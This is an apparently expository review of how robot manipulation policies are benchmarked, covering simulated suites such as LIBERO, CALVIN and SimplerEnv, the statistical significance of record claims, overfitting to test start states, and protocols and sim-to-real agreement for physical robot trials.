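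OpenVLA-OFT disregards language on some LIBERO suites, but not on LIBERO-Goal. Fei and colleagues had concluded more broadly, from a test with blank instructions, that it disregards language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) confirms the difference between suites with unreadable instructions. One policy trained on all four suites still succeeded in every LIBERO-Object trial and in 82% to 86% of LIBERO-Spatial trials, but in only 10% of LIBERO-Goal trials.

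A policy can have a language share of 100% without understanding the instruction, because it can treat the instruction as a label. The probe scored 98.8% on LIBERO-Goal with task numbers in place of instructions. Rewording the instructions is a better test of understanding. On LIBERO-Goal, rewording lowered the original OpenVLA's score by 37 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 10, which suggests that the older policy relied much more on the exact wording.

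### Records that may be due to chance

New policies often beat the previous LIBERO record by a point or less. A paired test could show whether such a gain is larger than chance would explain, but it needs the outcome of every trial, and most papers publish only averages. Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out which test results a pair of published averages allows. For trials scored as success or failure, their test statistic is

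Z = L / √[S/(S − 1) × Σₜ (mₜ − dₜ²/S)]

L is the new policy's total number of extra successes, and S is the number of trials per task. For task t, mₜ is the number of trials in which the two policies had different outcomes, and dₜ is the new policy's net gain. The gain is significant at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645. L can be calculated from the averages, but many values of mₜ and dₜ are consistent with them, so the team calculated the largest and smallest possible sums.

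If a record rises from 97% to 98% on ten tasks with 50 trials each, the new policy succeeded in five more trials than the old one. At best, it succeeded in five trials that the old policy failed, all on a single task, and lost none, which gives Z = 2.33. At worst, it gained 15 trials and lost 10, spread evenly over the tasks, which gives Z = 0.99. The averages don't show which happened. Starting from 97%, a gain below 0.6 points is never significant in this test, and a gain of 1.6 points or more always is.

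By this standard, only 19.8% of record claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv are provably significant. The shares are higher on RoboCasa (53.3%) and RoboTwin 2.0 (73.7%), partly because fewer papers report results on them and the scores are further apart.

The other 80% of LIBERO claims are not refuted. Some would probably pass the test if their authors published every outcome, and a real improvement can be too small for 500 trials to detect. A provable gain is also limited evidence on its own, because the test treats the tasks and trained policies as fixed and doesn't correct for choosing the best of several versions on the test set.

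### Redrawing the test

A policy can overfit to either the particular start states in a benchmark's official test or the narrow distribution those states came from. Jiang and colleagues redrew the tests to look for both kinds of overfitting.

New start states from the same distribution barely changed scores. Over 10,000 new LIBERO trials per policy, the success rates of three policies changed by −0.6, +0.3 and −0.1 points. On CALVIN, new instruction sequences changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks. Some of this variation comes from the computer hardware. In one comparison, changing only the processor altered the simulated motion in all ten tasks.

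Widening the distribution of starting positions in the test mattered much more. CALVIN's usual protocol trains policies at three tables and tests them at a fourth. Blocks start in varied positions during training but always in the same positions in the official test. The team redrew the test positions from the training range and ran the same 1,000 chains of instructions.

| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, redrawn positions | Share lost |
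|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

Jiang and colleagues point out that later policies lost more tasks, but all three lost a similar share of their official scores, between a fifth and a quarter. The results are therefore weak evidence that later policies are more closely fitted to the test.

The official score clearly overstates how well these policies do across the training range. It is less certain that fitting is the cause, because the official positions could be easier than most. The altered test also uses a table that is new to the policies, so it is partly outside their training distribution. A useful control would be to test a controller that is given the blocks' positions. If it did equally well in both sets of positions, the redrawn ones would not be harder to reach.

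Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, ran that control on a LIBERO-Object task. The suite's files declare a 5 × 5 cm region for each target, but in six of the ten tasks the target stands at a single point in all 50 official start states. Across the ten tasks, the targets occupy two areas of the table. A hand-written controller that used no images and reached for the average position succeeded in 25 of 30 official trials. When the team drew positions from the whole declared region, the controller succeeded in 10 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 when given the true position, so the new positions were not harder to reach. This shows that the shortcut exists for one task, but not that trained policies use it.

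In SimplerEnv's block-stacking task, different changes hurt different policies. Raising the blocks on supports cut X-VLA's score from 60% to 31% and Dexbotic's from 45% to 27%, but two weaker policies showed no clear loss. Swapping the colours in the instruction lowered the weaker policies' scores by about 10 points and had no clear effect on the stronger ones. The training data includes both colour orders, in 41 and 30 demonstrations, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain that loss. The results with raised blocks are harder to interpret because the task has only one fixed camera. Jiang and colleagues suggest that policies may assume every block sits on the table because height is hard to judge from the image, so some of the failures could come from partial observability.

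### LIBERO-PRO and memorised motions

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the LIBERO scenes more drastically. They altered the objects' colour, texture or size, moved them to new regions, reworded the instruction, replaced the task with another using familiar objects and actions, or changed the surroundings. They ran 50 trials per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the 40 tasks on the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

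| Policy | Original | Appearance | Position | Wording | New task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97.1 | 95.8 | 0 | 97.5 | 0 | 67.6 |
| π0 | 92.2 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 92.2 | 0 | 41.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 20.9 | 95.7 | 1.1 | 52.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies memorise sequences of motions. In their examples, the arm followed almost the same path when the team moved the target, removed it, replaced it with an unrelated object, or turned the instruction into nonsense. This is better evidence of memorisation than the low scores, because a policy that was locating the target should behave differently when there is none. It also suggests that the high scores for appearance and wording may reflect memorised motions, like the high scores with masked targets in *LIBERO-VPro*.

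π0.5 doesn't fit this account completely. With the objects moved, it succeeded in at least 88% of trials on seven tasks and in at most 2% on 28. The average of 21% therefore describes almost none of the tasks. The 50 trials of one task also share the same new region, so they are not independent evidence about new layouts.

### Weak generalisation or fitting to the test

Jiang and colleagues object that the altered scenes in LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus lie outside the training range. A policy that fails there may just generalise poorly. If it fails in conditions that its training covered, unfamiliarity can't be the reason, and the policy is more likely to have been fitted to the official test.

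In LIBERO-Object, the official target positions lie within 5 mm of those in the demonstrations, so reaching for the soup and reaching for a fixed point fit the data equally well. If a policy fails when the soup moves 10 cm, it is therefore hard to tell whether it learned to reach for the fixed point or sees the soup but can't adapt its motion.

Policies may also fail because moving an object makes the task too hard. This can't explain the whole collapse on LIBERO-PRO, because the language-model controller GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score there. To control for difficulty, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, moved the target in LIBERO-Object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the 27 of 50 placements where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA scored 97.8% on the official start states and 22.1% at the new placements, while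 π0.5 scored 98.2% and 89.5%. These are still tests of generalisation, but they show that two policies with nearly the same official score can generalise very differently.

π0.5 scored only 17% on LIBERO-Object when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. Their new layouts had no comparable filter, so they probably included harder ones. Execution settings can matter as well. π0.5's 89.5% fell to 40.2% when it carried out 50 motions before taking a new image instead of ten.

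Ide and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on scripted demonstrations that included the official start states but none of the new placements. On one task, the policy's official score stayed at 100% while its success at the new placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Training on LIBERO's own human demonstrations had a milder effect, an average loss of 6.6 points. These results suggest that the two explanations are compatible, because further training on a narrow distribution preserved the official score but removed much of the generalisation that the policy already had.

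Whether a condition is inside the training range depends on the training data as much as on the test. The policies that Fang and colleagues had trained only on clean scenes scored between 25 and 76 points lower in RoboTwin 2.0's randomised setting. The probe, which was trained on 500 randomised demonstrations per task as well as 50 clean ones, scored 60.4% in clean scenes and 59.4% in randomised ones. Because it had been trained on the kind of variation that the test contained, its one-point loss doesn't show that it is robust in general.

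### What to randomise

The CALVIN and LIBERO-Object audits support drawing starting positions from the full training range. New random seeds are not enough if the distribution stays narrow. Positions outside that range are also worth testing, but separately, and only where another policy or controller has shown that the task is possible. A policy that fails outside the range needs more varied training or a better way to generalise. If scores drop for starting positions inside the training range, the official test is too narrow to describe what training achieved.

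The instruction tests support putting several possible goals in the same scene. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies the objects and their placement, checked this by giving π0.5 random instructions from the benchmark. The policy succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

Testers should also keep the text constant when they change the scene. LIBERO-Plus adds strings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to the instructions in 85% of its altered tasks. When Ide and colleagues removed these strings, two versions of the SmolVLA policy gained 18 to 52 points, depending on the suite. Eight other policies, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, changed by at most 8 points, so the strings account for little of the large losses that Fei and colleagues found for those two when the camera or starting pose changed.

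To address the SimplerEnv shortcut, Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks either restrict training data or require researchers to report how close it is to the test. They also want difficulty to come from varied objects and scenes rather than from a gap between training and test data that others can close by collecting new demonstrations.

Wide variation doesn't keep a benchmark difficult for long. RoboTwin 2.0 did well in the audit of June 2026, but Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* that the best average score in its randomised setting later rose from 46% to 76% between August and October. They consider a benchmark saturated when the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. By November, LIBERO, SimplerEnv and RoboTwin 2.0 were all saturated. On RoboDojo, a newer benchmark for two-armed robots, the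 best policy they rated was expected to succeed at least half the time on 44% of the tasks.

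## Trials on physical robots

In a laboratory, daylight changes, grippers wear, and a person puts the objects back by hand after each trial, so a scene can't be restarted from exactly the same state for every policy, as it can in a simulator. A good procedure can't remove these differences, but it can keep them from favouring one policy over another.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a procedure for learned policies and illustrates it with Franka arms that pushed a bowl, flipped and served a pancake, and folded a T-shirt. The researchers worked at Toyota Research Institute, which used many of the same steps in the 1,800 physical trials of its later study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*.

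### Deciding what counts as success

Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024) recommend writing a detailed success criterion before the first trial, because observers can disagree about the same trial. When three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and put the cup down so that it tipped over, two counted the trial as a failure and one as a success. A detailed criterion might be, for example, that the robot pours out all the ice and returns the cup to the table without tipping it over. They recommend that the task's designer write the criterion and someone else apply it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in it.

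The criterion should also fix when a trial ends. In the Toyota study, the operator decided when to stop a physical trial. On a task that involved turning a mug upright, policies succeeded more often on the physical robot than in simulation, where a time limit applied. When the team cut the physical recordings off at the same limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

A rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions that the evaluator answers during each trial, can locate a failure within the task. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used one to compare three policies on the pancake task:

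| Question | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot flip the pancake? | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Did it pick up the pancake? | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Did it complete the whole task? | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C succeeded in only 17% of trials, but nearly all its failures came from one step, lifting the pancake after flipping it.

Software can check some criteria from the robot's own sensors. For the bowl task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wanted the gripper to stay clear of the table while it pushed. They wrote this as a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time: whenever the contact reading c is above 100, the gripper's height z must be above 0.25. The rule also gives a margin for each trial,

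margin = lowest value over time of max(100 − c, z − 0.25)

A negative margin means the robot broke the rule. If the robot never touches the bowl, c stays near 20 and the margin is about 80, much higher than when the robot pushes the bowl correctly. One of the six policies often scored about 80 for this reason. Testers should therefore read such a safety score together with the success rate.

The Toyota team aimed for a task difficulty that would give success rates of around 50%, because two policies that both succeed almost always, or almost never, are hard to tell apart. Success rates depend heavily on task difficulty, so the team puts more weight on the differences between policies than on the rates themselves.

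### Preparing the starting scenes

Testers should choose the starting scenes at random before the test and save them, so that every policy is tested on the same ones. An operator who invents each scene on the spot may start to favour arrangements that work. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people who record demonstrations learn how to set up a scene to make success most likely, and advise against using them as evaluators. To recreate a saved scene, the operator can use marks on the table or an image overlay like the Toyota team's.

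The T-shirt trials show how much the starting scene can matter. Two policies each made five attempts from each of five starting arrangements of the shirt. Policy A succeeded in 18 of 25 trials and policy B in 20. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so on the other two, A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. If the testers had given A only the three easy arrangements and B only the two hard ones, A would have scored 100% and B 50%, although B did slightly better overall.

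Saved scenes can also help detect other changes in the laboratory. Policy A had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on four of the old arrangements, but after the team reorganised its laboratory, it failed all eight trials on them. On the two easy arrangements among the four, it went from 10 successes in 10 trials to none in 4, a difference that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The shirt started in the same place, so the cause was probably a change in the surroundings, lighting or cameras. Running a few trials with a familiar policy at the start of every session would detect a change this large.

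Matching by eye has limited precision. If an image 640 pixels wide covers 80 cm of table, one pixel corresponds to 1.25 mm, and an operator who aligns an object to within four pixels can still be 5 mm off. An error of that size hardly matters when a robot pushes a bowl, but it can determine whether the robot gets a plug into a socket.

When no single view covers the workspace, an overlay on one camera isn't enough to recreate a scene physically, and an operator would need reference images from several angles. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has scenes like this in its 35 simulated tasks for a two-armed humanoid, with objects spread over a half-circle around the robot. It tests every policy on the same 50 random scenes per task in familiar surroundings and another 50 with new backgrounds, new lighting and denser clutter. The robot also has to look around to do the tasks. In familiar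 surroundings, a policy that could turn the head and torso succeeded in 63.0% of trials, compared with 0.3% for a version without those movements.

### Mixing and hiding the policies

Suppose fading daylight steadily lowers every policy's chance of success from 70% to 50% over a session of 100 trials. If policy A runs in the first 50 trials and an equally good policy B in the last 50, A will average about 65% and B about 55%. Running more trials in this block order would make the false gap look more certain. If the policies alternate instead, the expected gap shrinks to 0.2 points, and randomising the order within each pair removes it on average. The same precaution works for a gripper that slowly loses its grip or an operator who gets tired.

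The operator also shouldn't know which policy is running. Someone who hopes that the new policy wins may place objects more carefully for it or score borderline cases in its favour. Hiding the policy's name is not always enough, because some policies are easy to recognise by how they move. The language-model controller that Jia and colleagues tested, for example, is slow enough to tell apart from a VLA. Even then, the reset stays fair if software chooses the policy only after the operator has confirmed that the scene is ready. A second person can then score photographs of the final scene without seeing the motion.

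### Keeping a record of every attempt

Physical trials can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a loose cable or a network failure, and operators often repeat them. If operators decide case by case which trials to discard, they can change the result. For example, a policy that succeeds in 12 of 20 trials has a success rate of 60%, but if the operator blames three of the eight failures on the equipment and discards them, the rate rises to 71%.

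Testers should decide in advance which faults make a trial invalid and publish the number of discarded trials for each policy. An emergency stop caused by the policy's own motion should normally count as a failure. A useful log records the starting scene, the policy's code, the time, the reason the trial ended and any correction to the scene after the reset. The times let testers check for drift, and the reasons help them distinguish a dropped object from a robot that never moved.

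### New tabletops, low light and clutter

Among the studies in this section, *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of physical trials with altered scenes. The researchers trained two versions of Fast-WAM on the same 250 demonstrations of five two-armed tasks. One version learned from ordinary images. For the other, they used cut-out pictures of objects and coloured patterns to cover part of all three camera images in half of the training samples. The covered share varied at random from none of the image to all of it. The motions that the policy had to learn stayed the same.

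Both versions received uncovered images in the tests. The team ran 30 trials per task in the original scene and in each of four altered scenes, for 1,500 trials in total. Each success rate in the table comes from 150 trials, and the losses are in percentage points.

| Scene | Ordinary training: success | Loss | Covered images: success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.7% | | 86.0% | |
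| Blue tabletop | 0.7% | 80.0 | 78.0% | 8.0 |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3% | 79.3 | 65.3% | 20.7 |
| Low light | 10.0% | 70.7 | 72.7% | 13.3 |
| Distractors | 49.3% | 31.3 | 56.0% | 30.0 |

Ordinary training produced a policy that worked on one tabletop and almost nowhere else. Training with covered images raised success by 63 to 77 percentage points on new tabletops and in low light. In *ActiveArena*'s simulated scenes, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 35.6% to 2.1% when the background, lighting and clutter changed.

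The paper describes no blind scoring, interleaving or matched starting scenes for these trials. Their absence could not explain gains of more than 60 points, but it could explain the differences of 5 points in the original scene and 7 points with distractors, as could chance alone (p is between 0.2 and 0.3). The team trained each version only once, so retraining could change the size of the gain.

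Distractors lowered the average success of both versions by almost the same amount, so there is no sign that the new training made the policy more robust to clutter. The effect varied widely between tasks. When the robot had to put a red block on a plate, distractors reduced the ordinary version from 27 successes in 30 trials to 1, and the other version from 29 to 8. When it had to lift a black bag, neither version lost more than two successes.

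Ding and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in simulation, where covering images in training raised success on RoboTwin by 44 points in clutter and 12 under altered lighting. On the physical robot, the gains were 7 points with distractors and 63 in low light. The conditions have similar names but differ in severity. The simulated lighting lowered the ordinary version's success by only 9 points, which left little for better training to recover.

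### Blurred images on a real arm

*SGMR* (2026) introduces a policy that builds on π0.5 and uses its recent motions to correct the next ones. The researchers compared it with π0.5 on a six-jointed arm in three tasks: stacking blocks, putting a block on a plate and putting earphones in a box. Each policy made 90 attempts in each condition, and people scored the results.

| Condition | SGMR | π0.5 |
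|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Image noise | 82 of 90 | 74 of 90 |
| Scene camera moved | 74 of 90 | 66 of 90 |
| Objects rearranged | 84 of 90 | 80 of 90 |

The "noise" consisted of four kinds of blur plus synthetic fog, each at three severity levels, for 15 settings in total. The researchers applied it only to the scene camera and left the wrist camera's images clean. In each setting, they kept details such as the direction of motion blur or the pattern of the fog fixed from frame to frame. The test therefore doesn't cover random pixel noise or loss of detail in both views.

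Under these conditions SGMR succeeded in 91.1% of trials and π0.5 in 82.2%, a gap of 8.9 points. Even if all 180 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from −1 to 19 points, and p would be about 0.08. The noise result therefore doesn't establish that the two policies differ in success rate. If the true rates match the observed ones, detecting the gap with 80% power would take about 228 trials per policy.

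The trials are also not fully independent, because they share only 15 noise settings. Using the same settings for both policies prevents either from getting milder images, but the gap between them may vary from setting to setting. Suppose SGMR were 27 points better in five of the settings and no better in the other ten. The average gap would still be 8.9 points, but as an estimate of the gap in new settings of the same kind, it would have a standard error of about 6 points instead of 5. The paper gives only totals, so readers can't tell whether the advantage came from many settings or from a few.

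The new policy, SGMR, did better than π0.5 in all four conditions, succeeding in 328 of 360 trials overall against 306. If the trials were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). This supports the conclusion that SGMR is better overall on these tasks, but doesn't establish that it is more robust to noise. SGMR lost 6.7 points and π0.5 lost 13.3, but the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 18 points, which includes zero.

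### Automatic scoring under sensor noise

People scored the trials in *SGMR*, but Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, let cameras and software do it. Two fixed depth cameras record the table after the robot has finished. The software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and compares the box around the moved object with a box at the target position:

overlap = volume that both boxes share / total volume that the boxes cover

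The overlap is 1 for a perfect placement and 0 when the boxes don't touch. A trial succeeds if the overlap exceeds a threshold for that task. RADAR scores executed motion because the measurement depends on where the object ended up.

Studies that score predicted motion compare a policy's planned motions with a reference, without moving a robot. In addition to their trials, Ding and colleagues showed each policy the same simulated state with different backgrounds and measured how much its planned motions changed. Across 13 training methods, policies whose plans changed less succeeded more often with new backgrounds (a correlation of −0.97). Such a measurement takes few resources and can help explain a failure, but a policy with a stable plan can still miss the object.

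In RADAR, π0.5 did best of five policies, with 17 successes in 32 unaltered trials. The team then repeated the trials under seven changes:

| Change | Successes in 32 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Robot's starting pose | 12 |
| Instruction wording | 5 |
| Lighting | 4 |
| Sensor noise | 4 |
| Overexposure | 2 |
| Underexposure | 2 |
| Background | 0 |

The fall from 17 to 4 successes under sensor noise is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001), despite the small number of trials. Chen and colleagues don't specify the noise in these trials, so readers can't link the result to a particular camera fault. RADAR's general protocol lists random errors in depth images and small errors in camera calibration, but the dataset for training the policies contains only colour images and robot states.

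They summarise the same result as a fall in expected overlap from 0.261 to 0.068. This doesn't mean that the robot placed every object less accurately, because failed trials count as zero. The published figures match the formula

expected overlap = average over the four task groups of (success rate × mean overlap in successful trials)

Most of the fall in score therefore comes from fewer successes. In the tasks with three blocks, for example, the mean overlap in successful trials hardly changed (0.48 without noise and 0.47 with it), while the number of successes fell from six to one. The formula also gives each task group the same weight, although the simplest group has only four trials and the others have eight or ten. Two successful trials in that group account for about two thirds of the score under noise.

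The complete failure with a new background agrees with the physical trials of Fast-WAM on new tabletops. But a change in light or background might also affect the cameras used for automatic scoring. To rule this out, testers could put an object at a known position in each condition and check that the software measures the same overlap.

### Late plans on a conveyor

Most of the physical tests above used objects that stayed still until the robot touched them. *Mind the Gap* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a low-cost arm that had to pick moving objects off a conveyor and sort them by weight. The team added artificial delays to the policy's computation and compared two ways of dealing with them.

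In naive asynchronous control, the robot carries out its current action chunk while the network computes the next one, then switches as soon as the new chunk arrives. The two chunks may not fit together, so the arm can jerk. In the team's method, the network also receives the motions that the robot will carry out during the computation and plans a chunk that continues from them. Each cell in the table comes from 50 trials. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³.

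| Delay | Naive control: successes | Naive control: jerk | Team's method: successes | Team's method: jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 50 | 0.75 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 200 ms | 47 | 0.80 | 48 | 0.78 |
| 300 ms | 45 | 1.01 | 48 | 0.82 |
| 400 ms | 40 | 1.28 | 45 | 0.88 |

The fall from 50 to 40 successes with naive control is clear evidence that delay causes failures (p = 0.001). The evidence that the team's method prevents them is weaker. At 400 ms, the difference between 45 and 40 successes could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and even with all four delays combined, the difference is only 191 to 182 successes in 200 trials each (p of about 0.1). The method does appear to make motion smoother. Between 100 and 400 ms, jerk rose by 71% with naive control and by 17% with the team's method. The paper doesn't specify whether a success in this test meant only grasping the object or also sorting it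 correctly.

When the robot instead stood still until each new chunk was ready, π0 grasped none of 50 objects, whereas similar pauses had hardly affected success in *HOMEWARD*'s static scenes.

### Weight, contact and other things a camera misses

The conveyor task is also partially observable in a way no camera can fix, because the objects look identical but weigh either 50 or 350 grams. Xu and colleagues gave the policy both the commanded and the actual positions of the arm, which lags further behind its commands when it lifts a heavy object. With both signals, Diffusion Policy correctly sorted 41 of the 46 objects that reached the sorting stage. With only the actual positions, it correctly sorted 20 of 36, little better than guessing.

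The same signals also helped π0 when the socket was hidden. In one version of a plug task, the holes stay visible to the robot throughout, and π0 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials both with and without the commanded positions. In another version, the plug covers the holes just before it goes in. Adding the commanded positions in this version raised success from 8 of 20 trials to 16 (p = 0.02), because they helped the policy distinguish a plug pressing against the socket's surface from one sliding in.

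With a history of nine time steps of positions and commands, π0 sorted 48 of 49 objects, up from 18 of 30, because the lag appears only during the lift. On the visible plug task, however, the longer history lowered success from 19 to 12 of 20 trials. Xu and colleagues think the policy had learned to continue past motion instead of checking the current alignment, a risk that Kadam and Parsa also describe.

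Physical conditions can also change without looking different. When Xu and colleagues attached a 500-gram weight to the arm and changed the surroundings, the policy with both signals still succeeded in 8 of 10 microwave trials, while the one without commanded positions failed all 10. A randomised protocol that varies only images and object positions would not detect this kind of fault.

### Several robots and several laboratories

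A trial on one robot in one laboratory can show which of two policies works better there, but not how much the result depends on that setup's camera mounts, joint wear or lighting. The Toyota study checked this to a limited extent by changing the objects in some tests and the robot station in others. A policy pretrained on many tasks but not fine-tuned was statistically indistinguishable from single-task policies when the objects changed, but did worse when the station changed.

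After fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was significantly better than the single-task policy on two of five physical tasks with altered objects or stations, and never significantly worse. Fifty trials per policy on each task can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 28 percentage points or more, so the policies may also differ on the other three.

A shared fleet makes it possible to test on many robots, but comparisons can be unfair if the policies run on different ones. Suppose the same policy's success rate varies between robots with a standard deviation of 10 points. If policy A runs on one robot and policy B on another, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 14 points, however many trials each robot runs. If every robot runs both policies, any advantage a robot gives to both cancels out. Some robots may still suit one policy better than the other, and only testing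 on more robots can reduce that uncertainty.

Laboratories can even use different tasks if each compares two policies side by side in the same scene. The Bradley–Terry model combines such results by giving every policy a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 75%, the model predicts that A will beat C in 90%, even if no laboratory has tested A against C. But the model assumes that one number describes each policy. If A is better at folding cloth and C is better at inserting plugs, the ranking depends on how many laboratories chose each kind of task, just as an average success rate depends on the distribution D. A ranking also does not measure absolute success rates, so the best policy may still fail most of the time.

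RADAR automates part of this work. Users connect their policy to a central server, which queues requests and assigns each to a robot. A moving platform resets the scene, and the system scores the result automatically, as described above. This removes the operator's influence and lets tests run overnight, but only for tasks that a machine can reset. Resetting blocks on a table is much easier than resetting a folded shirt or a pancake.

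Remote access also adds a delay that varies between users. The policy runs on the user's computer, so the time between an image and the resulting motion includes network delay as well as the policy's computation and the robot's response. On the conveyor, increasing the delay from 100 to 400 ms lowered the score from 100% to 80%. Two users with the same policy but different connections could therefore get different scores, so a shared platform should publish the measured delay with every result.

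## How well test scores predict real-world performance

A test can predict three things about real-world performance: which policy is better, how often each one succeeds, and how much a fault such as a frozen camera lowers that success rate. A test can get one of these right and the others wrong. For example, a simulator that overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points still ranks the policies correctly. A simulator that is accurate in clean conditions can still badly misestimate the effect of a frozen camera.

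### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually run several policies both in simulation and on a robot, then compare the two sets of success rates. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. If Sᵢ is the simulated success rate of policy i, Rᵢ is its physical success rate, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest difference in physical success rate from any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over the N policies:

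MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrong(i, j)

Here wrong(i, j) is 1 if simulation and robot disagree on the order of i and j, and 0 if they agree. Lower values are better. Consider four invented policies:

| Policy | Simulation | Robot | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 10 points |
| C | 60% | 60% | 10 points |
| D | 30% | 20% | 0 |

With averages of 65% and 50%, r = 1,500/√(2,100 × 1,400) = 0.87. The simulator ranks B above C, although C scores 10 points higher on the robot, so the MMRV is (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5 points, or 0.05.

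Neither r nor the MMRV measures how close simulated success rates are to real ones. Subtracting 30 percentage points from every simulated rate would turn an average overestimate of 15 points into an average underestimate of 15 points, but would leave both measures unchanged.

Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) because Pearson correlation can penalise a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but not along a straight line. Small random errors can also change the correlation a lot when the policies are about equally good. But if all the physical success rates lie within 5 percentage points of each other, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator reverses the whole order.

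A correlation over a handful of policies is also very uncertain. The usual approximation converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(N − 3). For r = 0.9 and five policies, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.71. The 95% interval for z is 0.09 to 2.86, which converts back to r between 0.09 and 0.99. With ten policies the interval for r is 0.62 to 0.98, and with twenty it is 0.76 to 0.96. With three policies the formula gives no interval. These intervals treat the tested policies as a random sample of the policies the reader wants to compare.

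### Rankings in simulation and on robots

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER (also known as SimplerEnv), a set of simulated scenes designed to copy a laboratory just closely enough to preserve the differences between policies. To match the robot's motion, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed the recorded path. To match the images, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects. They tested versions of three policies (RT-1, RT-1-X and Octo) on two types of robot in about 1,500 trials and found a strong correlation between simulated and physical performance.

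That result has not held for newer policies. Hickok cites a 2026 study of five policies with 1,115 physical trials, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking from the physical trials. One limitation is that a pasted photograph suits only a fixed camera, and most recent VLAs also use a wrist camera. A correlation measured on policies trained with real data also can't be assumed to hold for policies trained inside the simulator, such as the small ones that Jiang and colleagues built for SimplerEnv.

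*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the camera problem by reconstructing a real scene from a two-to-five-minute video. The method represents the scene as many small coloured discs, which software can render from any viewpoint, including that of a moving wrist camera. A physics simulator computes the contacts. The team also briefly trained the policies on simulated demonstrations from other scenes and tasks, to adapt them to rendered images. Simulated and physical success rates then correlated at 0.9 on average across the reconstructed environments. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a physical benchmark in which different laboratories compare policies in pairs.

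For SO-101 Bench, Hickok ran the same trained policies in simulation and on a physical arm. None had been trained on real data from the test setup. Each policy attempted 45 layouts once in each setting, for a total of 225 trials per setting. To recreate a layout on the real table, the operator projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the overhead camera's view.

| Policy | Simulation | Robot | Overestimate |
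|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 points |

The simulator and the physical trials rank the five policies in the same order, so the MMRV is 0 (interval 0 to 0.17). A random ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the physical one. However, the physical trials don't firmly establish that order. π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single success, and the language-model controller's lead over Galaxea 0.5 could be due to chance (p = 0.30). The only clear gap between neighbouring policies is from Galaxea 0.5 to GR00T N1.7 (p of about 0.01). The study is therefore good evidence that the simulator separates the two best policies from the other three, but weak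 evidence that it orders the policies correctly within each group.

Pearson's r was 0.90, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.97. Hickok resampled the trials and kept the five policies fixed, so this interval describes the uncertainty for these policies. The interval calculated above, 0.09 to 0.99, is much wider because it applies to a new set of policies.

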